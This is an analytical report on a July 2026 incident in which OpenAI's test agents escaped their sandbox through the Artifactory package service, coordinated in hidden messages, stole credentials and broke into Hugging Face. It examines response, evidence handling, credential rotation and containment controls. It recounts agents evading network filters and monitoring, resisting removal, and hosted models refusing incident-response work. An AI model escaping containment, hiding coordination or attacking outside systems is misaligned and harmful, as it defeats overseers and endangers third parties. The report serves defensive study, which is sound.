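The alert of 27 June concerned a port sweep, in which a program tries many network entry points to see which respond. According to OpenAI, responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using Artifactory, the internal package service, to exchange messages and move through the network. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. Some suspicious traffic is normal in a test of hacking ability, so the activity was easy to explain as innocent. Agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory on the evening of 26 June, but nobody noticed until 5 July.

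An outage that day made responders look more closely, and they found an unauthorised user, plug-ins that could run commands, and altered settings. They treated the problem as a compromised service and had a rebuilt Artifactory online about five and a half hours after opening the incident. Tests resumed on 7 July, and an agent reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July.

Both responses dealt with what was wrong inside OpenAI, but not with why the agents were trying to get out or whom they might reach if they did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* points out that another team had seen agents reach the internet without permission a month before the June alert. Anyone who had considered that observation together with the port sweep would have had reason to suspect a danger to other companies.

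OpenAI has since changed how it handles alerts. It now monitors the agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also writing a list of triggers for escalation, including agents coordinating across separate runs and agents bypassing another company's security. It is building tools to stop every test of a given kind at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

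The rule about pausing is probably the most valuable change, because in June the test continued unless someone could show that it was dangerous. On 19 July, a security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's stores, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. A pause within an hour of the alert would have prevented the agents from reading those secrets. This is only a rough guide to the rule's value, because the 30-minute rule does not cover the tool that raised the alert. The rule will also interrupt legitimate research, and after many false alarms, staff may become quick to declare the next one false.

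### The weekend at Hugging Face

The agents first read a Hugging Face worker's private files early on Saturday 11 July, and their last recorded action was on Monday afternoon. Several of the company's security tools produced signals during the attack, and noze attributes the slow response to a failure to connect them. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, says that an AI system did combine them into a warning but did not rate it as critical or page the on-call staff. Hatagale's version fits better with Hugging Face's first notice, in which the company says that correlating signals revealed the compromise.

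Hugging Face has changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This change would not have helped with a warning that the system had rated too low, so the company also has to rate warnings accurately.

Paging a responder quickly could have limited the damage. The agents first ran code on a worker at 16:07 UTC on Saturday and, by noze's timing, gained control of several clusters at 22:43. A responder who started work within an hour of that first command would have had more than five hours to isolate the worker before the agents controlled the clusters.

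Rating such warnings is hard because most of what the agents did failed. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as writing that "the successful path was hidden inside the noise". Hatagale counts only 56 actions that carried data out, about 0.3 percent of the total. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, recommends focusing on outcomes that matter whatever route the attacker took, such as a worker collecting credentials or someone using them from an unfamiliar place. It also advises companies to combine records from individual machines with the cloud provider's records of account activity, since a stolen credential may leave no further trace on the machine it came from.

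Elastic demonstrated its product by replaying the intrusion with mock data, which shows how the product presents an attack but not how often it would catch one. Hatagale proposes a more demanding test, in which a company replays the recorded attack against its defences and notes which action sets off the first alarm. The company should also check whether the same alarm goes off during ordinary work.

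### Cutting access without losing the evidence

Shutting down a launchpad, the obvious response, can destroy evidence because sandboxes are often temporary and stopping one can erase its contents. If Modal or its customer had deleted the launchpad after a complaint, Hugging Face would have lost the logs it used to build much of its timeline.

Cutting a single hop can also warn the attacker. A human intruder who loses one connection may hurry to copy data, set up another way in or destroy records. The July agents expected most attempts to fail, so they may have treated a blocked route as just another failure, but they had other channels ready. Responders therefore need to find as many routes as they can and close them at the same time, which requires agreement between organisations that may never have been in contact before.

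Waiting for a perfect plan, or watching what the intruder does, is worse when the attacker is using the compromised machine against another company, because the delay then risks that company's data and not mainly the owner's. NIST, the US standards institute, warned in its 2012 guide to incident response that an organisation may be liable if it knowingly lets a compromise continue and the attacker uses its system against others.

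The best trade-off is usually to copy the compromised machine's disk, memory and connection records, then block its outgoing traffic without deleting the machine. In a cloud service, this can take minutes. If the attack is still doing damage and copying would take long, responders should block the traffic first, since copying can wait once the machine is cut off from other systems.

OpenAI followed a similar order with the storage account at Organization 1, where it preserved the agents' files before removing them from public view. Those files contained the Hugging Face credentials that led the two companies to compare their findings. If OpenAI had asked for the files to be deleted without preserving them, it might have taken much longer to discover that its agents were responsible. However, preserving evidence does not guarantee that anyone will understand it. On 5 July, OpenAI had also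 preserved the storage of the compromised Artifactory, which the agents had used for their messages, but it did not understand what those messages meant.

Responders also need a communication channel that the intruder cannot read, because a plan to close every route at once is of little use if the intruder sees it beforehand. The July agents obtained tokens for Hugging Face's internal messaging service, and the 956 secrets they read at OpenAI included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

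By cutting off network access on 13 July, Hugging Face stopped the launchpad from being used against its own systems, but only Modal or its customer had the authority to shut down the machine. OpenAI's detailed list of events does not include the time of that shutdown.

### Taking logs from someone else's machine

In the summary quoted by Schneier on Security, Hugging Face says it retrieved the agents' logs during its "counter-intervention to stop the intrusion", but does not explain how it got them or who agreed to it. On 30 July, it was still describing the application's operator as an unknown third party, which suggests it had not asked the operator directly. Modal could have arranged access or supplied a copy.

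Permission matters because a victim has no general right to enter a computer that is attacking it. Neither the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act nor Britain's Computer Misuse Act contains an exception for victims, and US bills to create one in 2017 and 2019 failed. The usual objection is that the attacking machine probably belongs to another victim, as it did here, and that a mistaken or clumsy counter-attack could damage an innocent company's systems.

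Two features of the July case gave Hugging Face less freedom than they might seem to. The application ran code from anyone on the internet, but its owner had invited people to submit exploits for testing, not to read the machine's logs. The agents had also connected the machine to Hugging Face's private network. Hugging Face was entitled to monitor and cut that connection, but owning the network did not make it the owner of the machine.

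The safest basis for sharing a customer's logs is the customer's consent. A cloud provider's contract normally lets it investigate abuse and suspend a machine, but not necessarily share what it finds. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts providers from disclosing what customers store with them, unless the customer consents. The Act is less strict about giving another company records such as connection times, although contracts and privacy laws may still prevent it. If the customer refuses or cannot be found, police can ask the provider to preserve records for 90 days while they seek a legal order. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, so this route was open to it.

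Outsiders could collect some useful evidence without permission. During the incident, HiddenLayer, a security firm with no part in the chain, noticed two public repositories that the agents were using to exchange material. Its automated systems catalogued 544 items and retrieved 510, including the source code of many of the agents' tools. Criminals could have copied the same files as easily, which is one reason to treat any credential in them as public.

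Responders must also be able to show later that the evidence is genuine. Losey argues in *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence* that security teams will need to preserve, understand and defend the records of what agents did. For logs from another company's machine, this means keeping an untouched original and recording who copied it, when and with whose permission. Hugging Face could check the launchpad's logs against its own, since the same action often left a trace in both.

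### When AI models refused to examine the attack

Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, many of them compressed or scrambled. It used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline and list the exposed credentials, which it says took hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, which noze identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, but their safeguards blocked many of the requests because the company was sending large amounts of real attack code.

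Hugging Face instead ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The model identified how the agents had scrambled their data and found the key, which they had left in the logs. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face did not yet know who was behind the attack, so sending evidence to outside AI companies could have meant sending it to the one whose models had broken in.

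There is a good case for the refusals. If someone submits attack code, says it came from their company's logs and asks how it works, a full answer would help a responder repair the flaw, but it would also help an intruder fix an attack that had failed. The provider sees the same words from both and cannot check the story. Hugging Face itself wrote that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", and added that its experience was not an argument against having them.

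Attackers can download GLM-5.2 too, which weakens this case. Refusals by hosted models protect people only to the extent that those models are more capable or convenient than the alternatives. Refusals also hinder defenders more than attackers in an emergency, because an attacker can spend weeks beforehand choosing a model or finding a way round its safeguards. Some of the help Hugging Face needed, such as unscrambling a file to see which passwords it contained, gives an attacker little new ability. A safeguard that allowed this but still refused to improve an exploit would do less harm to responders.

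Another solution is verified access, in which a provider checks an organisation's identity and purpose in advance, then relaxes some safeguards for the organisation's security staff. The idea was already in use before the July intrusion. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and Anthropic announced its Cyber Verification Program in April. Hugging Face says it shared its feedback with the providers whose models had refused. OpenAI's plan, published in August, describes changes to the company's own tests, monitoring and response, but none to outside responders' access.

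A company that has just been breached may have had its AI keys stolen, and a thief with a verified company's key would also get its relaxed safeguards. Verified access should therefore depend on something the thief is unlikely to have, such as a staff member's physical security key, and the provider should be able to move that access quickly to a clean account. Companies also need to be verified before an incident, because an intrusion can be over before a provider finishes checking an application.

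Hugging Face advises companies to test a capable model on their own machines before they need it. Running AI models is Hugging Face's business, but a small company may lack the hardware or staff to do it. Such a company could arrange in advance for a response firm to run a model, though the firm would then see the company's secrets.

### Replacing every stolen credential

Rotation has to be nearly perfect, because an attacker needs only one working credential to return. Suppose a company has lost 50 secrets and has a 98 percent chance of revoking each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent.

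The table extends the calculation. The agents took Hugging Face's VPN key from a store that held 136 secrets, and they read 956 secrets at OpenAI on 19 July. Each percentage is the chance that at least one secret survives, not an estimate of what happened at either company.

| Secrets to revoke | 98% success on each | 99.9% success on each | 99.99% success on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 5% | 0.5% |
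| 136 | 94% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 956 | Almost 100% | 62% | 9% |

Failures are rarely independent. A team is more likely to forget a whole group of secrets, such as those belonging to an old service, than to miss single ones at random. A flawless rotation is therefore more likely than the table shows, but a failure can leave many credentials working. The biggest risk is an incomplete list. If Hugging Face had relied on its plain search of the logs, it would have missed three-quarters of the secrets in them, even if it had revoked everything it found. Replacing every secret the intruder could have read is safer, and Hugging Face did begin a wider precautionary rotation.

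Speed matters because stolen credentials spread. Once the first credentials from a Hugging Face worker were on the agents' message board, removing the agent that stole them would not have stopped other agents from using them.

Before replacing secrets, responders should cut the intruder's access to the place where the new ones will be stored. Otherwise the intruder may read the replacements, as may have happened at Aqua Security. They should replace signing keys next, because anyone who holds one can issue new tokens as fast as the company revokes old ones. OpenAI's agents regained administrator access on 19 July with a signing key that earlier agents had stolen six days before. They did not need hidden software in the system to return, so a search for it would not have shown how they could get back in.

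In a chain, no single company can do all of this. Hugging Face could cancel the tokens it had issued to its users, but the agents had also taken dozens of its keys for other companies' services, and it had to replace each of those through the company that issued it. If a responder finds someone else's credential, the issuer is usually the best party to contact, because it can cancel the credential without waiting for the holder. The warning should identify the credential without including it in full, since an attacker could obtain the message too.

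### Removing the attacker and rebuilding

The July agents had made themselves difficult to remove piece by piece. Hatagale describes a group of programs on eleven of Hugging Face's machines that could restart themselves, so deleting one would have done little. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines and closed the flaws in its dataset processing. At OpenAI, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages, then began rebuilding the whole cluster and its database and storage. Rebuilding is expensive, but responders don't have to prove that they have found every change the agents made.

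Because the attacker was a model rather than a person, OpenAI also had to shut it down. It had reported by 23 July that all work with the research model's family had stopped, and it locked down the weights. On 29 July, it found and shut down another version that was still running with little traffic. Hugging Face could not have done any of this, however thoroughly it cleaned its own systems, and it could not have known that the shutdown was incomplete.

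Companies further along a chain also depend on others for recovery. To restore a system safely, they need a copy from before the intruder arrived, and the company where the intrusion started may be the only one that knows when that was. AI companies may not have backups of their models, which are expensive to train. Fortune (2026) reported that the security firm Sysdig had found ransomware, run by an AI agent, that targeted trained models on company networks.

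### What the published guidance covers

In April 2025, NIST replaced its 2012 guide with SP 800-61 Revision 3, which makes incident response part of its broader framework for managing cybersecurity risk. NIST advises organisations to include suppliers in their incident planning and response, and to preserve the integrity and origin of evidence. This advice suits a case like Drift, where the customer knows the supplier and can write duties into a contract. It is less useful in a case like Hugging Face's, where the company had no reason to plan with someone it didn't know who was renting a machine from Modal.

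The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes how AI companies can voluntarily share information about incidents and flaws with the agency, and gives checklists of what to include. A central contact is valuable when a victim doesn't know whom to call, a problem Hugging Face had on 16 July. But a company has to recognise an incident before it can report one. OpenAI's staff had the June alert and saw no reason to call anyone.

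In *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, recommends building contacts in advance, identifying everyone a flaw affects and coordinating when to publish. This approach suits the flaws in Artifactory well. The contacts would also help during a live intrusion, but the publication timetable would not, because weeks of agreed silence can protect users from an unrepaired flaw but would leave the next victim exposed to an active attacker.

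None of the three explains who should cut access first when the machines belong to strangers. A cloud provider that learns one of its customers' machines is a launchpad could use the following sequence, while its lawyers handle any legal notices separately:

1. Reply to the victim immediately through a channel the attacker is unlikely to control. Ask for the source address, exact times and whether the attack is continuing.
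2. Identify the machine and copy its disk, memory and connection records. If the attack is causing damage and copying will take more than a few minutes, block outgoing traffic first.
3. Otherwise, agree a time with the victim, so that it can close its side at the same moment, then block the traffic. Keep the machine.
4. Telephone the customer, whose account and email may be compromised. Ask for consent to share the logs with the victim. If the customer refuses or does not answer, share what the law and the contract allow and preserve the rest for the police.
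5. Search the records in both directions. Warn every other target, and tell the owner of any machine that was controlling the launchpad.
6. Ask the issuers of any stolen credentials to revoke them, starting with signing keys and administrator accounts.
7. Check whether the attacker got beyond the customer's own machine, and tell the victim the result. Let the application reopen only from a clean copy, with a login and limits on outgoing connections.

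## Limiting how far one breach can spread

If Modal's customer had required a login, the July agents would have needed another system to attack from. They might well have found one, because they had the whole internet to search. The value of any single precaution depends on how many other routes an attacker has, and we can estimate that value with a simple model.

### Counting the routes

Connections between systems can be drawn as a directed graph, where each system is a point and an arrow runs from A to B if something held at A gives access to B. That could be a token, a network connection, or the ability to publish an update that B installs automatically. Access may run only one way. For example, Drift's servers held tokens for customers' Salesforce accounts, but a customer's Salesforce account did not give access to Drift. The reach of A is every system that can be reached by following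 arrows from A, in any number of steps.

An attacker will fail to follow some arrows, for instance because a token has expired. Let q be the chance that an attacker who controls the start of an arrow reaches its end. If these chances are independent, the chance of completing a path is the product of the q's of its arrows. For a path of three arrows, each with q = 0.5, that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

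An attacker with several separate paths needs only one of them to work, so the chance of success is one minus the chance that every path fails. If there are five paths and each fails seven times in eight, the attacker's chance of getting in is 1 − 0.875^5, or about 49 percent.

If the defenders halve q on every arrow to 0.25, each path works 1.6 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one of the five works falls to about 8 percent. The table compares this with smaller efforts.

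| What the defenders do | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% |
| Remove one of the five paths | 41% |
| Halve q on one arrow in each path | 28% |
| Halve q on all fifteen arrows | 8% |

A barrier achieves far more on a link that all the paths share than on a single path, where even closing it completely leaves four others open. At OpenAI, Artifactory was close to being such a link because it was the agents' main route to the internet. A barrier there would have protected Hugging Face, Organization 1 and Modal's customer at once.

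### Shared credentials and repeated attempts

The calculation assumes that success on one arrow doesn't affect the others. A shared credential breaks that assumption. Suppose a company has five clusters, and an attacker has a 50 percent chance of reading the administrator's credential stored in each. If each cluster has its own credential, the chance of losing all five is 0.5^5, or about 3 percent. If all five store a copy of the same credential, the attacker needs to read only one copy, so the chance of losing all five is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97 percent.

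Hugging Face had this problem with the connector that several of its clusters shared. According to trackr.live's technical commentary *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026), the agents gained administrator control of two clusters within one second of each other.

If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of working, 300 attempts give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. A defence that makes each attempt unlikely to succeed is therefore weak against an attacker who can try thousands of times. Removing the route from one system to the next is better, because repeated attempts don't help the attacker if there is no route to find.

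However, attempts are often less independent than they look. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes the agents using one exploit on six copies of the same program within six minutes and getting identical results. The agents learned no more from six attempts than they would have from one. Identical copies are also a risk for the defender, because an exploit that works on one worker probably works on all of them.

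Nobody can measure q precisely for a real company, so the percentages can help compare defences but not predict breaches. The map of arrows is useful even without numbers, because a company can list what each system holds and what each item opens, then look for points with an unexpectedly large reach.

### What each control removes

*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, on skybrian-links.exe.xyz, reproduces parts of Hugging Face's account. In it, the company says the agents exploited unsafe processing of datasets, exposed cloud metadata, overly broad access and long-lived credentials. It calls these weaknesses familiar and says a capable human could have exploited them too. The controls against them are also familiar, but each has a drawback that helps explain why companies put it off.

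| Control | Arrow it removes or weakens | Cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived, narrow tokens | From a stolen token to later or wider access | Software must keep renewing tokens, and stops if the issuer fails | An intruder who is still inside can request new ones |
| One credential per cluster | From one cluster to the rest | More credentials to issue and replace | Little help if one store holds them all |
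| Blocked access to cloud metadata | From a program to the identity of its host machine | Programs that relied on that identity need their own | An intruder who controls the whole machine can get round it |
| Filtered outbound traffic | From a compromised machine to outside systems | Staff must maintain a list of permitted destinations | A permitted service can relay traffic elsewhere |
| Login on applications that run code | From the public internet to the machine | Users need accounts or keys | Keys leak |
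| Pinned software versions | From a vendor's release process to its users | Security fixes arrive only when someone updates the pin | A pinned component may fetch others that nobody pinned |
| Approval of OAuth grants | From an outside vendor to employees' accounts | Administrators' time, and delays for employees | An approved vendor can still lose its tokens |
| Scanning for leaked secrets | From a public page to an account | False alarms, and broken software when an issuer cancels a token still in use | Scanners miss unfamiliar formats and secrets that someone has encrypted |

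An expiry time limits how long a stolen credential can be used. HiddenLayer found that on 11 July, the agents stole an AWS credential that lasted just over six hours and put it in a public repository two to three hours after AWS issued it. Anyone else who found it there had three or four hours to use it. The same material included a database credential with no expiry time, which would work until somebody replaced it.

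The AWS credential's short lifetime gave good protection against people who found it later, but much less against the agents, who took about six and a half hours to get from their first command on a worker to control of several clusters. They could also obtain new credentials along the way. trackr.live explains that the agents posed as the machine hosting a worker and requested tokens belonging to other services from the cluster. The cluster issued the tokens as normal, and they were valid for 24 hours. A shorter lifetime would have made the agents request tokens more often, but restricting which tokens that machine could request might have stopped them.

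Token expiry doesn't protect against a stolen signing key, because whoever holds the key can issue new tokens. The usual remedy is to keep the key in a device or cloud service that signs tokens without releasing the key. trackr.live notes that Amazon's key service now supports the type of key that the agents took from Hugging Face. If Hugging Face used that service, it would depend on it every time it issued a token, and an intruder who controlled a program with permission to request signatures could still request them for false tokens. trackr.live therefore recommends a separate checking service that would refuse to sign a token for the wrong user, service or length of time.

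A company can also mark each token for use with only one service, so that a thief cannot use a storage token to access the system that controls the cluster. According to a correction by trackr.live, which had originally argued the opposite, this would not have limited the damage from Hugging Face's stolen signing key, because someone with the key can write whatever mark the target expects. Marking tokens still takes little effort and protects against the theft of individual tokens.

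Tailscale suggests replacing the reusable key that let the agents join Hugging Face's private network with workload identity federation. A build machine then proves its identity with a short-lived signed statement from the platform that runs it, so the company has no permanent key to store. This would have prevented the Modal-hosted launchpad from joining with a key copied from a secrets store, but an intruder on a genuine build machine could still obtain a signed statement.

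#### Metadata and broad permissions

Cloud machines can get information about themselves, including temporary credentials, from an internal address called the metadata service. Any program on the machine can often do the same unless the company blocks it. Hugging Face's workers had this access, and the agents used it to pose as the host machine. noze reports that Hugging Face didn't block access for programs across the whole cluster until after the incident.

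The block would have removed one of the most useful steps in the attack, but probably not every route to the same place. HiddenLayer found that the agents had gained control of a host machine in three independent ways. In one route described by trackr.live, the agents used a storage program's permission to start other programs anywhere in the cluster, and started one with access to the host's entire disk. That step required no software flaw, so a company that had installed every security update would have been just as exposed.

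#### Traffic through permitted services

OpenAI's outbound filter worked as designed on 9 July but did not contain the agents. According to OpenAI, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to reach the internet, and the network controls blocked it. The agent then went through Artifactory, which had permission to fetch packages from outside. The filter had closed the direct connection from the sandbox to the internet but left open the connections from the sandbox to Artifactory and from Artifactory to the internet. A company that filters traffic therefore has to cover every service that fetches things on a program's behalf.

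#### Updates, grants and leaked keys

A waiting period can supplement pinning. PyPI blocked each of LiteLLM's poisoned releases, in March and October, within two hours, so a company that waited a day before installing any new version would have avoided them all. The same wait would also delay urgent security fixes, which is a serious drawback when attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Waiting also depends on somebody else finding the problem first. A crash on a user's computer exposed the March release, so if every user had waited, the discovery might have come later.

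Requiring administrators to approve OAuth grants would have helped Vercel more than it would have helped Drift's customers. An administrator at Vercel might have questioned an employee's request to give an office assistant app full permissions. Drift's customers had generally approved the product deliberately, and its access to sales records was reasonable for what it did. Strict approval can also lead employees to copy work documents into personal accounts, where the company has no control over grants.

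Scanning works best when the issuer does it, because the issuer can recognise its own tokens and cancel them. The 14 credentials that the agents used to upload datasets were in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site, so the company was well placed to find them first. Finding a leaked secret must be followed by cancelling it. LiteLLM's staff noticed their exposed master key quickly in May, but it still worked when an attacker used it more than four months later.

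### Controls that held

Hugging Face's systems refused 84 operations against its stores of credentials and cluster keys, but Dubach notes that the agents still read one stored object containing 136 keys. That single read was enough for the attack to continue. The number of refusals reflects the attacker's persistence as much as the quality of the defence. The refusals did protect the secrets those operations targeted, and they left records that a responder could have acted on.

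trackr.live reports that another Hugging Face control, a rule on what the build pipeline would execute, stopped malicious edits to the build scripts later in the chain. The agents still got the pipeline to run a small program, so the rule prevented the most dangerous use of the pipeline but not every use.

Modal's isolation between customers also held, but the July intrusion did not test it severely, since OpenAI describes no attempt to reach Modal's other customers. The same agents did break out of inner layers of isolation at OpenAI, where they had a reason to. The evidence supports Modal's statement that nobody crossed the boundary between its customers, but it is weaker evidence on whether a determined group of agents could have.

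In the ten-hour ransomware case that Unit 42 investigated, the attacker's agents tried to plant hidden access in the main version of a repository's code, but branch protection stopped them. This rule blocks changes to that version unless they meet set conditions, such as review by another person. The agents still created ways to return through login keys, cloud identities, build pipelines and two other kinds of system, so the rule didn't keep the attacker out of the company.

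LiteLLM had a similar rule in October, but the attacker used the owner's token to override it. Unit 42 recommends branch protection that nobody can alter and review by several people. With both in place, an attacker who steals an owner's token cannot use it to change the released software, but the company also cannot skip review to fix a fault in the middle of the night.

### What Hugging Face and OpenAI changed

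Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, blocked the metadata service, and introduced stricter admission controls, which are rules about which programs a cluster will start. These rules can block a program that requests access to its host's entire disk, no matter who submits the request. Some legitimate storage and monitoring tools need that access, so the company has to allow exceptions, and an intruder who takes over one of those tools gets the same access.

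OpenAI repaired Artifactory in early July, but the agents then found another flaw in it. After 20 July, the company removed Artifactory from the research environment. Removing it inconveniences researchers more than repairing it, because their programs still need packages from somewhere, but it doesn't require OpenAI to find every flaw before the agents do.

OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, with one set of network restrictions around each sandbox and another around the whole cluster. High-risk tests can no longer reach the internet, directly or through another service, and can use only a store of saved web content. OpenAI is also making it harder for a compromised service to change its own network restrictions, and is building tools that use its models to regularly attack its research systems and look for gaps.

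Two layers of security help to the extent that they fail independently. If each has a 10 percent chance of failing and the failures are independent, an agent gets through both 1 percent of the time. If one administrator's credential can switch off both, the figure could be close to 10 percent. OpenAI says its controls must be independent for this reason, but outsiders cannot easily check whether they are. By 19 July, a single intrusion had given agents credentials for both Artifactory and the tool that monitored OpenAI's systems.

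Instructions to the model are another possible layer of protection. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym when it ran them with the instructions and software from its public coding product. That is a large improvement, but some agents may still attack when many run at once. Suppose that 700 agents each had a 50 percent chance of joining an attack, and better instructions cut this to 0.5 percent. The expected number of attackers would fall from 350 to between three and four, but if the agents decided independently, the chance of at least one attacking would still be 97 percent. Dubach distinguishes between prompts, which can tell a model to stay inside a boundary, and network rules, which can enforce it.

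### Who should do the work

Dubach would assign each control to whoever owns the system. The organisation running a test would control its goal, model, tools and starting environment, cloud providers would control the isolation in their services, and the company under attack would control its own detection and response. This is a sensible starting point, because normally only a system's owner can close a route that leads from it to another system. But the owner may have little reason to close it, since leaving it open mostly endangers other organisations.

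There is a good case for holding customers like Modal's responsible. The customer chose to put the application on the internet and knew what it was for, and adding a login would have been easy. Cloud contracts usually require customers to secure their own software and let the provider suspend them for abuse. But many such customers are small teams or researchers with no security staff. A rule that relies on all of them will fail somewhere, and one failure is enough for an attacker.

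Legal liability is also an uncertain incentive for them. Hugging Face had no contract with Modal's customer, so it would probably have to argue negligence, which would require showing that the customer owed it a duty of care and that the open application caused the loss. Courts in the United States and England are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses between strangers. The customer could also argue that the agents would have found another machine.

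Providers can block the same attack route for thousands of customers at once by changing default settings. Modal advises its customers to require logins and restrict outbound connections, but making these the defaults would also protect customers who never read the advice. Tailscale says that safer defaults could have reduced the risk at Hugging Face, although its software had no flaw in this case. Vercel's customers had to mark a secret as sensitive to get the stronger protection, and the attacker read the ones they had left unmarked.

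The objection to restrictive defaults is that a provider doesn't know what each customer is trying to do. Some sandboxes need access to the open internet, and some applications are meant for the public. Customers will switch off a default that gets in the way too often, though the looser setting is then a deliberate choice. Providers also have limited financial reason to act, because in their standard contracts they commonly cap what a customer can recover and promise nothing to outsiders.

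EU law is moving some of this work to software makers. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will generally require products sold in the EU to have secure default settings. The requirement would cover a product like Artifactory more clearly than a pure cloud service like Modal's. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. Only individuals can claim under them, so they would not compensate a company in Hugging Face's position.

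The organisation where the chain starts bears the most responsibility when its own agent is the attacker. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that OpenAI's sandbox was badly designed for hostile code because isolated agents could all reach one shared component with network access. Horatau points out that browser makers assume an attacker will eventually break a sandbox, so they add further barriers around it. The agents' skill still mattered, since they found flaws that nobody had reported, but OpenAI was testing for that skill and had good reason to plan for it.

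The case is weaker when the chain starts with a stolen credential. Salesloft and Aqua Security were victims as well as sources of danger. Salesloft charged businesses for a service that held their tokens, so it is reasonable to expect it to pay to protect those tokens. Customers can ask for contract terms on storage, deletion and prompt warning, though small ones will usually have to accept the vendor's standard terms. Aqua gave Trivy away, and free software licences normally disclaim liability. Making publishers of free software pay for every later loss could lead many to stop publishing, which would leave users with fewer security tools.

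OpenAI should have carried most of the burden of preventing the July intrusion. It knew what the agents could do, had the money to contain them, and could have blocked nearly every path with better barriers at the start. For the wider problem, safer defaults from providers probably offer the largest gain for the effort, because they protect even customers who are careless or have never heard of the risk.

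Under either answer, the next company still has to protect its own systems. trackr.live argues that organisations should contain their agents and also assume that containment will fail. Hugging Face did not control how OpenAI built its sandbox, but it decided what a preview worker could access. Narrower permissions for that worker would have limited the July agents, and they would also limit a criminal whom no contract or court can reach.
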